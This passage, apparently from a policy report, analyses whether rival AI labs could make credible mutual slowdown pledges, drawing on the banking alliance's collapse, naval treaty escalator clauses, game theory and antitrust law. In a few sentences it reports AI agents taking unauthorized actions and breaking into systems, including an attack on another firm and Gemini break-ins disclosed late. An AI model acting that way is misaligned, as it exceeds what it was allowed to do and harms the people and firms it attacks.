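| 31 December | Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley leaves |
| The following week | JPMorgan, the last of the six biggest American banks, leaves |
| Early 2025 | Five large Canadian banks, five of the six Japanese members and Australia's Macquarie leave |
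| April 2025 | The alliance loosens its rules |
| Summer 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| August 2025 | The alliance asks its members to vote on ending membership |
| 3 October 2025 | The members agree, and the alliance closes at once |

Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that Republican politicians had been warning banks about their membership, and that some American lawmakers alleged it broke antitrust rules. The American banks that left were few but large. ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks’ climate ambitions?* calculates that the departures of December and January reduced the total assets of member banks by 22 percent. The alliance still had 135 members after Macquarie left, about a tenth fewer than at its peak.

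The alliance tried to keep those members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it gave banks more flexibility over their climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), and dropped the requirement to align with a warming limit of 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left anyway. Looser rules made membership less demanding but also less valuable, and they did little for a bank whose critics objected to its being a member at all.

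### Did the banks follow one another?

A string of exits can look like a cascade even if no member is reacting to the others. If a change in politics makes membership a burden for everyone, all of them may leave at about the same time.

This is the more natural explanation for the American exits. All six banks left within about five weeks, and all were based in the same country and faced the same accusations. None gave an official reason, but ABN AMRO argues that the main cause was the shift in American climate policy. The pressure also reached asset managers. A similar alliance for them suspended its work in January 2025, soon after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left.

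Better evidence of a cascade comes from the summer, when Barclays left and said that the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition", according to Insurance Journal (2025). European bankers had valued the alliance partly because it gave them access to other banks, and each exit reduced that benefit. Barclays gave the number of remaining members as its reason for leaving, which is how a threshold works. But the statement is not proof, because a bank might prefer giving that reason to admitting that it feared American politicians.

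Both explanations can also be true at once, because a shock can raise every member's threshold. In one version of the lab example, departures stopped with three members left. Suppose a new law now makes the pledge harder to keep, so each lab needs one more partner than before. C then needs four members and D needs three. After E and A leave, B and C leave too, followed by D, and no members remain.

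Something like this may have happened to JPMorgan. It became the last of the six biggest American banks in the alliance, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. Politicians had threatened all six, but JPMorgan would have had to face them alone if it had stayed.

A cascade of departures could run faster among labs than it did in the banks' alliance, because leaving a working pledge would change more. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) examined European credit records and found no evidence that alliance members had cut lending to the industries they had targeted. Leaving also changed little at first. By March 2025, five of the six American banks still had their own climate targets and Wells Fargo had abandoned its goals, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. A lab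 that left a working pledge would start to race, and the remaining signers would lose customers as well as a fellow member.

### Have labs copied one another's looser rules?

The same question applies to the labs' own safety policies. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that some of its protections might depend on other labs, OpenAI added its escape clause that April, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. This order would fit a slow cascade, but all three labs also faced stronger competition and a new American government hostile to AI regulation, so a common shock would fit the same dates.

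Three changes spread over a year are too few to separate the explanations. The evidence for a cascade would be clearer if a lab weakened a particular safeguard and named the rival that had done so first. OpenAI's clause requires the company to acknowledge such an adjustment publicly, so the first use of the clause should leave a record. Little else would stop a lab from weakening its safeguards. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and considers the labs' voluntary commitments the most weakly designed.

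Labs can also copy one another's stricter rules, as OpenAI did when it matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators.

### Matching a rival without ending the treaty

Between the world wars, naval powers found a way to respond to a rival's new ships without giving up all their limits, but their first attempt, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, did not include it. Any of the five parties could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

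The London treaties that followed had "escalator clauses". Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930) applied when a country not bound by the treaty's tonnage limits built new warships. A party that thought these ships endangered its security could exceed its own limits after telling the others how much more it needed to build and why. The others could then make a proportionate increase in the same class of ship, while the remaining limits stayed in place.

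Parties to the 1930 treaty soon used the clause for their own convenience. In 1936 Britain decided to invoke it over four cruisers, and Japan then prepared to invoke it to keep extra submarines. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the American reply that Japan was the sole judge of its own security but had to use Article 21, the treaty's only method for raising the limits.

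The United States, Britain and France added a delay in their 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. If an outsider authorised or acquired an oversized ship, a party that wanted to depart from the treaty's limits had to describe the departure and give its reasons. The parties then had three months to consult on how to keep any departures as small as possible.

The treaty's signers used this procedure in 1938. They suspected that Japan, by then outside the treaty, was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit, but Japan would not share information. Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom* that there was no "completely convincing evidence". He still wanted larger battleships, with no upper limit, because he thought Japan's silence itself affected American security. France couldn't confirm the suspicion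 either, and warned its partners about the consequences of a first departure.

Britain and the United States gave formal notice around the start of April. On 30 June, after three months of talks, they agreed with France on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The minister in charge of the British navy told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached", according to Hansard (1938). Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany accepted similar terms the same day, and Italy joined in December.

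The clause therefore raised the limit and kept the remaining powers within it. It is hard to know how long the new limit would have held, because war broke out in Europe 14 months later. The United States had wanted no limit at all, so the least committed party again seems to have had the most influence.

The suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. But a lab pledge could not safely copy Hull's reasoning. If a signer could leave whenever an outsider kept secrets, every signer could leave on the first day, because hardly any company reveals its unreleased models. An escalator clause for labs should depend on something the custodian can confirm, such as an outsider's score on agreed tests. Signers would respond more slowly to a secret project, but they could not use a rumour as an excuse.

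Signers can use matching against a lab that leaves as well as against outsiders. The sliding scale suggested for the quorum also works here. If the other four labs cut their restraint to 40 percent after an exit, the lab that left does worse than if it had stayed, and the four still gain a little.

### What treaties ask of a member that leaves

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the exit terms of earlier arms and environmental treaties. These terms mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early, and none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose.

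| Agreement | Notice | Reasons required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | No | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes | North Korea, though many members don't recognise its exit |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Yes | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Yes | Nobody |
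| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first 3 years | No | The United States, twice |

(Finke gives the notice period of the non-proliferation treaty as six months, but the treaty sets three.)

Finke then considers an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train AI. It would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any country could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

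The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines an outsider that acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

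If no outsider could reach the frontier, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. But Japan gave notice at the first opportunity, so the treaty also shows that a signer may leave as soon as it is allowed to. Rival labs already face capable outsiders, and companies can rent existing data centres instead of building new ones. The labs would probably refuse to sign a pledge they could not leave, and some might find even four months too long to wait.

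### How long should the notice be?

A long notice period protects the labs that stay. Suppose they need four months to restart large training runs after they learn of an exit. A lab that leaves without warning gets 4 a month during that time instead of 2, for a total gain of 8. Two months' notice reduces the gain to 4, and four months' notice eliminates it.

But a lab deciding whether to sign must also consider the risk of being trapped in the pledge. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that an outsider makes a breakthrough, after which each signer loses 4 a month from restraint until it can leave. Before the breakthrough, a signer can expect to gain 2 a month for about ten months, or 20 in total. Each month of notice it must give before leaving reduces that total by 4.

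| Notice | Leaver's gain from surprise | Expected value of signing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 |
| 2 months | 4 | 12 |
| 4 months | 0 | 4 |
| 6 months | 0 | −4 |
| 12 months | 0 | −28 |

With these invented numbers, a four-month notice period removes the surprise and still leaves signing worthwhile, but a sensible lab would refuse to sign if the period were six months. If the breakthrough were half as likely, labs would accept any notice period shorter than ten months, so the right length depends heavily on how close the outsiders are to the breakthrough.

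The drafters can avoid much of this conflict by letting signers loosen their restraint sooner when an outsider catches up. Labs mostly fear being bound by the pledge in that situation, while the remaining signers mostly need protection from a lab that leaves for its own advantage. A signer could therefore loosen its restraint after one month if the custodian confirmed an outsider's breakthrough, but would have to give four months' notice to leave for any other reason.

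A lab that has announced its exit can still use the notice period to buy chips, hire staff and plan the training run it will start as soon as the pledge stops binding it. Finke points out a similar problem with any fixed end date. But the other signers would also know about the exit and could prepare at the same time.

### Other terms that slow a cascade

| Exit term | How it helps | How it can fail |
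|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The others may be able to fix the problem | The leaver judges its own case |
| Cooling-off review | The leaver has time to change its mind | It may leave later anyway |
| Suspension instead of termination | The signers can resume without negotiating a new text | A suspension with no end date is an exit |
| Proportionate matching | The leaver gains less, and some restraint survives | The limits may loosen step by step |
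| Replacement of a lost member | A new signer restores the numbers | Few labs could replace a leader |
| Duties that continue after exit | The leaver can't hide an earlier breach | A lab with no bond has little reason to comply |

Notice periods have sometimes worked for a while. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the non-proliferation treaty, reversed its decision before the notice period ended, and left ten years later. Suspension has a mixed record. The 1936 naval treaty let a country at war suspend its obligations if it specified which ones, but the parties had to agree afterwards on a date to resume. Russia suspended its part in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

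Only some labs could be replaced. If a pledge required the three leading labs and one other, SpaceXAI could replace Meta, but no lab could replace OpenAI.

The clause below combines these terms for a pledge with five signers and a 60-day waiting period before a lab uses a new model in AI research. The numbers are again invented.

> **Exit**
>
> 1. A signer may leave after giving the Custodian four months' notice. It must state its reasons, and the Custodian must pass them to the other signers.
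> 2. For the first two months, the signers must discuss, through the Custodian, any change that might persuade the signer to stay. The signer may withdraw its notice at any time during the notice period.
> 3. The leaving signer must keep this pledge and admit its Evaluator until the notice period ends. The Custodian may hold its bond for two further months to check that it did so.
> 4. After a first exit, the waiting period falls from 60 days to 24 for the remaining signers. It returns to 60 days if a replacement they all approve joins.
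> 5. If fewer than four signers remain, the Custodian must suspend the waiting period. The pledge ends after 90 days unless a replacement restores the number to four.
> 6. If the Custodian confirms that an outsider's model has come within 2 points of the signers' best on the Agreed Tests, any signer may shorten its waiting period after one month's notice. It must state the reduction it needs, and the other signers may make the same reduction.

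Paragraph 4 uses the 40 percent rule so that a lab has little to gain by quitting while the others keep restraining themselves. Like the sliding scale, this works less well if the lab expects the other four to restore full restraint later. Paragraph 5 covers the least committed signers, such as a lab that wants at least four partners. That lab may still leave after the first exit, but the others then have 90 days to find a replacement before the pledge ends.

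These terms would help if one lab left or an outsider caught up. They would probably not have saved the banking alliance, because looser targets and more time did not help banks that were under attack for belonging to it. If a government accused all five labs of breaking the law by joining a pledge, they might all give notice in the same week.

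## Can a lab sign a pledge that it expects never to have to keep?

A lab may sign a pledge because it expects the pledge never to take effect. Until enough rivals have signed, the lab gets credit for caution while developing AI as fast as before.

Suppose a lab would lose 2 if the pledge took effect, but signing improves its reputation with customers, staff and politicians by 0.2 in any case. If *p* is the chance of activation, the lab gains by signing when

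0.2 > 2 × *p*,

so it signs whenever it puts that chance below 10 percent. This can happen even when every rival seems likely to sign. If all five labs must sign and each of the other four has a 56 percent chance of doing so, all four will sign just under 10 percent of the time.

Several terms suggested for other purposes change this cutoff.

| Terms of the pledge | The lab bluffs if it puts the chance of activation below |
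|---|---|
| As above | 10% |
| A sponsor pays each signer 0.5 if too few sign | 28% |
| Leaving takes four months, at a loss of 2 a month | 2.5% |
| The custodian destroys the signatures if too few sign | It never bluffs |

Payments that encourage nervous labs to sign also reward bluffers, who sign because they expect the pledge never to take effect. Keeping signatures secret makes bluffing less rewarding. If the pledge fails, a lab that signed gets little credit because it can't prove it did, and any rival could make the same claim.

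### Why a promise may carry no information

The statements labs made in 2026 are mostly what economists call cheap talk. They require no sacrifice, do not bind the speaker, and are hard to check. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin ask when anyone should believe such statements. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once others believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true.

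In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann gave an example of a promise that is self-committing but not self-signalling. Two players get 9 each if both cooperate. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, while a player who plays safe gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 otherwise. Someone who plans to play safe will still promise to cooperate, because he gets 8 instead of 7 if the other player believes him and cooperates. He would make the same promise whatever he planned, so the other player learns nothing from it.

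The assurance version of the five-lab game has the same structure. A lab that races gets 1 if the other four slow down and −3 if they race, so even a lab determined to race wants the others to slow down. If it calls for a general slowdown, the others therefore can't tell from that call whether it would join one.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but left the details to case-by-case agreements.

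The charter named nobody to judge whether a rival had met the condition, so in practice OpenAI decides. It can deny that the rival is careful enough, that AGI is close, or that the rival is ahead. In September 2026, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful lab, was winning the AI race. That alone would not meet the condition, and OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause.

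The promise required little of OpenAI in 2018, when AGI seemed far away, but that doesn't prove it was insincere. OpenAI's leaders had discussed cooperation before they wrote it. Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) quotes a New Yorker account of a 2017 presentation by Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could avoid a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of labs. He recalled that Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. A company can adopt a promise even if some of its leaders don't expect to keep it.

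### Marketing, capture and impossible conditions

Critics made three main charges against the labs' 2026 calls for a slowdown. The simplest is that the calls are marketing, since a product that could destroy the world sounds impressive to business customers. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, made a subtler version of this charge in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. She argued that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for its credibility on safety, and that Amodei's September essay strengthened that credibility shortly before the company sold shares.

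In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A year later, Sacks said that labs could slow down without anyone's approval and that requests for government help were requests for protection from competition (Hindustan Times, *Making AI safer is not impossible*). In the same article, Aidan Gomez, founder of the smaller lab Cohere, asked whether a few dominant companies should set safety standards for the world.

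Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they get in its way. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that the call is an attempt to head off government regulation.

The last charge is that labs make pledges with conditions that nobody is likely to meet. Amodei's third step needs agreement between the United States and China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. A lab that offers to slow down if both governments agree may therefore expect never to have to do so.

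### How good are the replies?

Alexander has a good answer to the claim that the labs invented the danger. Amodei was already discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast interview, he said he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate. People with no AI company to promote are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Former employees have also given up or risked valuable shares to warn the public.

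This evidence shows that many people sincerely fear AI, but not that a lab would keep a promise when doing so would put it at a disadvantage. A lab's leaders could be terrified of AI and still think their company should win the race, perhaps because they trust their rivals even less.

Amodei's second essay is better evidence about regulatory capture than his first. According to thezvi, it argues that federal law should be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. A company trying to head off regulation would be unlikely to ask for this. Capture is also a better explanation for testing rules than for speed limits. Large companies can afford tests more easily than small ones, but a limit on the most advanced models mainly slows the leaders and gives companies like Cohere time to catch up.

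The objection about China applies only to part of Amodei's plan, because Anthropic did not wait for China before admitting evaluators. The American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Alexander, in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, argues that China has a stronger incentive to pause than the United States because it is behind. He also complains that critics keep attacking unilateral pauses when supporters have proposed mutual ones. Still, a lab that pledges restraint only if rival powers sign a treaty runs little risk of having to keep its pledge.

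### What have the labs given up?

When a lab sets back its own work without any promise from its rivals, that is stronger evidence than words. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January. He said that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the decision, and that the delay would last longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

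Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

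The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. By Gan's numbers, losing the full six weeks of lead would cost Anthropic nearly 4 percent of its value, or about $57 billion. If it lost only the two or three days of progress that Lifland estimates, the cost would be $3 billion to $4 billion.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading. This somewhat supports Milanesi's view that safety is an asset. But a one-day rise can have other causes, and Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay.

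The labs also made earlier sacrifices, most of them after something had gone wrong. Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its AI, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, citing safety, which counts against the theory that the warnings were meant to sell shares. But a company might have commercial reasons to repair a dangerous product, or to avoid selling shares soon after its agents attacked another firm. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither lab was stopping.

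These actions show that labs can exercise some caution on their own, as Sacks argued, but not what either lab would do if its rivals offered a larger, mutual slowdown.

### A pause that lapses if nobody follows

A lab could make its offer more convincing by pausing first for a limited time. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a lab stop training frontier models, or stop all research into new capabilities, and resume if others don't follow. The lab would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them.

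In the five-lab game, a lab that restrains itself alone for a month gets −2. If its rivals then joined it for a year, it would get 24, so a sincere lab would gain on average if it thought they were more than about 8 percent likely to join. A lab that didn't want a mutual pause would lose far more than the 0.2 it gained in reputation.

Irving wrote his post in reply to Alexander, who supports a global pause but opposes insisting that companies stop regardless of what their rivals do. According to thezvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks such demands would reduce the chance of a good outcome if no global pause came about. Irving replies that this objection doesn't work against a pause that lapses. He also disputes that a conditional promise is always easier to get than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about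 its rivals, which companies seldom do. An insincere signer could use the same ambiguity as an excuse.

### Would you want a pause that included everyone?

According to thezvi, Alexander asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Alexander had already supported a similar demand in March 2026, from protesters who planned to gather outside AI companies and ask them to stop research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do so. In *Open Thread 424*, he called this a reasonable request but thought such a pause very unlikely. He wrote that the protesters left out Google DeepMind because Hassabis had informally agreed to something like it in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest without making an explicit commitment.

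Hassabis may well have meant it, but he risked little by agreeing, because a single start-up anywhere could prevent the condition from being met. If a pledge has a 1 percent chance of taking effect, a lab that would lose 2 if it did expects to lose only 0.02 by signing.

Asking leaders what they want is still useful because it separates objections to pausing alone from objections to pausing at all. Amodei's second essay gives both kinds of reasons. thezvi presumes Amodei would oppose even a pause that included everyone, and thinks he should say so if that is true. Such an admission would be informative because it could hurt Anthropic's reputation for caution. It would be easier for Amodei to say he supports a pause that includes everyone, but rivals and employees could quote this back if Anthropic later refused a suitable offer.

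Amodei did make a different conditional promise in the essay. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Rivals can't trigger this promise, and Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met.

### Testing the labs for sincerity

The table applies the same five tests to each lab's public record up to early December 2026. "None known" doesn't rule out private plans.

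| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | SpaceXAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A condition that rivals could meet | Partly: nearby rivals slow down, but it names none | Barely: the charter clause, which OpenAI judges | Barely: every company must agree | No offer | No offer |
| A deadline for the offer | No | No | No | No offer | No offer |
| Resources for verification | Partly: broad access for six evaluators | Partly: four narrower projects | Partly: work on a standards body | None known | None known |
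| A funded plan for staff during a pause | Partly: staff moved during the delay | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Lobbying that matches its position | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Yes: it opposes joint standards |

No lab passes every test. Anthropic does best, though it has also said the most. It could easily add a deadline by announcing that it would slow down by a stated amount if OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the same text by 1 March. If they refused, everyone would know that the offer had failed and who had turned it down.

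Verification would cost little by the labs' standards. In *AI #189*, thezvi mentions a $5 million to $20 million prize from SFF, a charitable funder, for helping labs inspect each other. The top figure is about one four-thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. No lab has published a budget for checking a mutual slowdown. Paying an evaluator directly could also compromise it. Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron. A lab that wanted to show good faith could pay into the custodian's fund instead. Openness also matters, and Google has done poorly on it. KTVU reports that Google disclosed break-ins by its Gemini models only after the Wall Street Journal inquired.

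Keeping staff is a practical obstacle to any long pause. Researchers who receive part of their pay in shares may lose money if their company stops improving its models, and a rival can hire them. A lab that expected to pause would assign people other work in advance, offer pay that kept its value, and set money aside for both. In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. Its recent staff transfers show that it can move at least 100 people, but it has not published a plan for a year-long pause.

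Lobbying is harder to judge. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block dangerous training as well as releases, which is consistent with wanting to slow down. But in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Shapira links Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, to the slogan "You can't do safety from second place". A company that believed this would find it hard to keep any pledge that let a rival overtake it. Amodei takes a less absolute view in a footnote to his own essay, where he writes that Anthropic's strategy of influencing other labs by example still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

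OpenAI thinks governments should set the rules, but it is also planning an independent standards body with Google and Anthropic. The two positions are consistent only if the body is a temporary measure. Meta openly opposes joint standards and refuses to promise anything, which is at least consistent. Its refusal is also more believable than Musk's three-word agreement, because refusing may damage Meta's reputation.

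### When the others call the bluff

Even an insincere pledge can become hard to abandon. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. A lab that attracts such people with a pledge will employ more staff who expect it to keep its word. They may resign or protest if it doesn't, although Anthropic survived dropping its 2023 promise to pause.

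A signed contract is much harder to escape, because courts look at what people said and did and give little weight to their private intentions. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia landowner wrote out an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill. He later claimed he had been bluffing because he didn't believe the buyer had the money, but the court made him sell. A lab that signed a binding pledge because it expected a rival to refuse would be in a similar position if the rival signed.

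If signers paid their bonds only after the pledge took effect, a bluffing lab could refuse to pay. The custodian should therefore collect at least the first instalment with each signature and return it if the pledge never takes effect. If it does take effect, the bluffing lab would have to comply, cheat and risk its bond, or restrain itself for four months while it waited to leave.

This works if the other four labs want the pledge. If all five are bluffing, each may sign because it expects another to refuse, and the pledge may take effect by accident. All five would then want to cancel it, and they normally could, because the signers of a contract can usually end it by agreement. The custodian could do little more than publish the cancellation with all five names on it.

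## Is it legal for competitors to make such a pledge?

Labs could break the law by signing a pledge, even in good faith. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the core of American antitrust law since 1890, bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The agreement itself is the offence, so labs could be liable even if they never carried it out.

Read literally, those words would ban many ordinary contracts, so judges assess most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, or in themselves, whatever the companies' reasons for making them. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output, because rivals who jointly produce less can usually charge more.

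A joint pause looks much like a limit on output. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, describes it as an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Labs would say they were preventing a disaster, not raising prices, but a judge applying the per se rule would not consider that argument.

Antitrust law also applies to agreements about the pace of innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls so that none would feel pressure to install them first. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. A pledge among labs would delay a danger rather than a safeguard, but like the carmakers' alleged agreement, it would spare each company from having to keep up with a faster rival.

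Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and any one defendant can be liable for the whole sum. Suppose 50 million Americans pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a pledge makes those subscriptions worth 5 percent less than they would have been. Subscribers would lose $600 million a year, so the labs could owe $1.8 billion for each year of the pledge. The Justice Department can also prosecute executives for a clear violation, and they can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison.

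### The engineers who thought bidding was dangerous

The most awkward precedent for the labs is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that if engineers competed on price, some would do cheap and careless work that would hurt people.

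The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Without denying that bad engineering was dangerous, it held that Congress had already chosen competition and that competitors could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

The ruling limits what labs could gain by avoiding the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, a judge weighs only effects on competition, not all effects on the public. A lab could argue that shared safety tests help customers compare products, or that businesses will buy more AI if they trust it. Those arguments support common testing standards better than they support a slowdown.

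### Should judges treat AI differently?

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different in kind because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the labs. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. A stronger distinction is that a client can get a safer bridge by hiring a careful engineer, while a customer who chooses a careful lab is still exposed to an accident at a careless one. Competition therefore rewards labs less for preventing a shared disaster than it rewards engineers for building a sound bridge.

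The novelty of a pledge may also help it avoid the per se rule. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points to *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). In that case, the Supreme Court said judges might not apply the rule to a limit on output if they had little experience with the arrangement, or if rivals had to cooperate for the product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of a game. Labs can build models without one another's help, but no judge has much experience with pauses triggered by safety tests. A pledge that avoids the per se rule could still be illegal. The Court applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on televised college football and struck them down.

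Later courts have differed on how to treat claims that an agreement serves a social goal. In 1993 an appeals court reviewed an agreement among MIT and the Ivy League universities on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. It told the trial judge to give full consideration to the claim that the agreement opened the universities to poorer students. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the NCAA's argument that antitrust review should be relaxed because college sport served important social goals, and told the association to take that argument to Congress.

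Labs would probably get a fuller hearing than an ordinary cartel, but they could still lose after years of litigation. That prospect alone may stop a company's lawyers from approving a pledge.

### The terms that raise the risk

Felstead argues that the features that make a pause work are also the ones that help prove an unlawful agreement. He names four.

| Feature | What it does for the pledge | How a plaintiff could describe it |
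|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each lab can rely on the others | Proof that the rivals made an agreement |
| Notification | One lab's failed test pauses all of them | Competitors sharing sensitive information |
| Verification | Cheating becomes hard to hide | Competitors policing a limit on output |
| Penalties | Cheating becomes expensive | A fine for competing too hard |

A mutual conditional pledge is especially exposed to antitrust claims. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove that companies acted together rather than independently, but a lab that writes "I restrain only if all of you do" gives them that proof. A unilateral pledge carries little risk because nobody else is party to it.

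The legal risk also depends on what the labs pledge to do. A delay before release comes closest to a textbook limit on output, because customers have to wait for a finished product. A waiting period before a lab uses a new model in its own research should be easier to defend, because customers can have the model at once, although its purpose is still to slow the arrival of later models.

### Would a shared auditor solve the problem?

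Labs could avoid signing anything with one another by each making a separate contract with the same auditor, which is the version of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett prefer. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct agreement, particularly if the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion. He thinks the labs would then have at least an arguable case for being judged under the rule of reason. But one lab's failed test would still stop work at another, so the separate contracts could have the same effect as a joint limit.

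A 1939 case about cinemas shows how judges might still find a conspiracy in the arrangement. The manager of a Texas theatre chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to require cheaper cinemas to charge a minimum price for its films. Every letter listed all eight recipients. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the plan with one another, but in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* the Supreme Court held that they had conspired. Each knew that the others had received the same request, and each went along with a plan that needed all of them to take part.

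If each lab's contract took effect only when the others had signed, a judge would hardly need to infer an agreement among the labs. Their legal position would improve if they dropped that condition and each accepted the auditor's rules whatever its rivals did. But one lab could then be bound by the rules while its rivals were not, which the pledge was meant to prevent.

Another risk is that competitors who exchange detailed plans may use them to coordinate prices or products. The custodian can reduce this risk by telling signers only whether each lab has complied.

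### *Buist v. Anthropic*

A court may soon consider some of these questions. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The customers allege that the companies made an unlawful agreement, but no court has found that they did.

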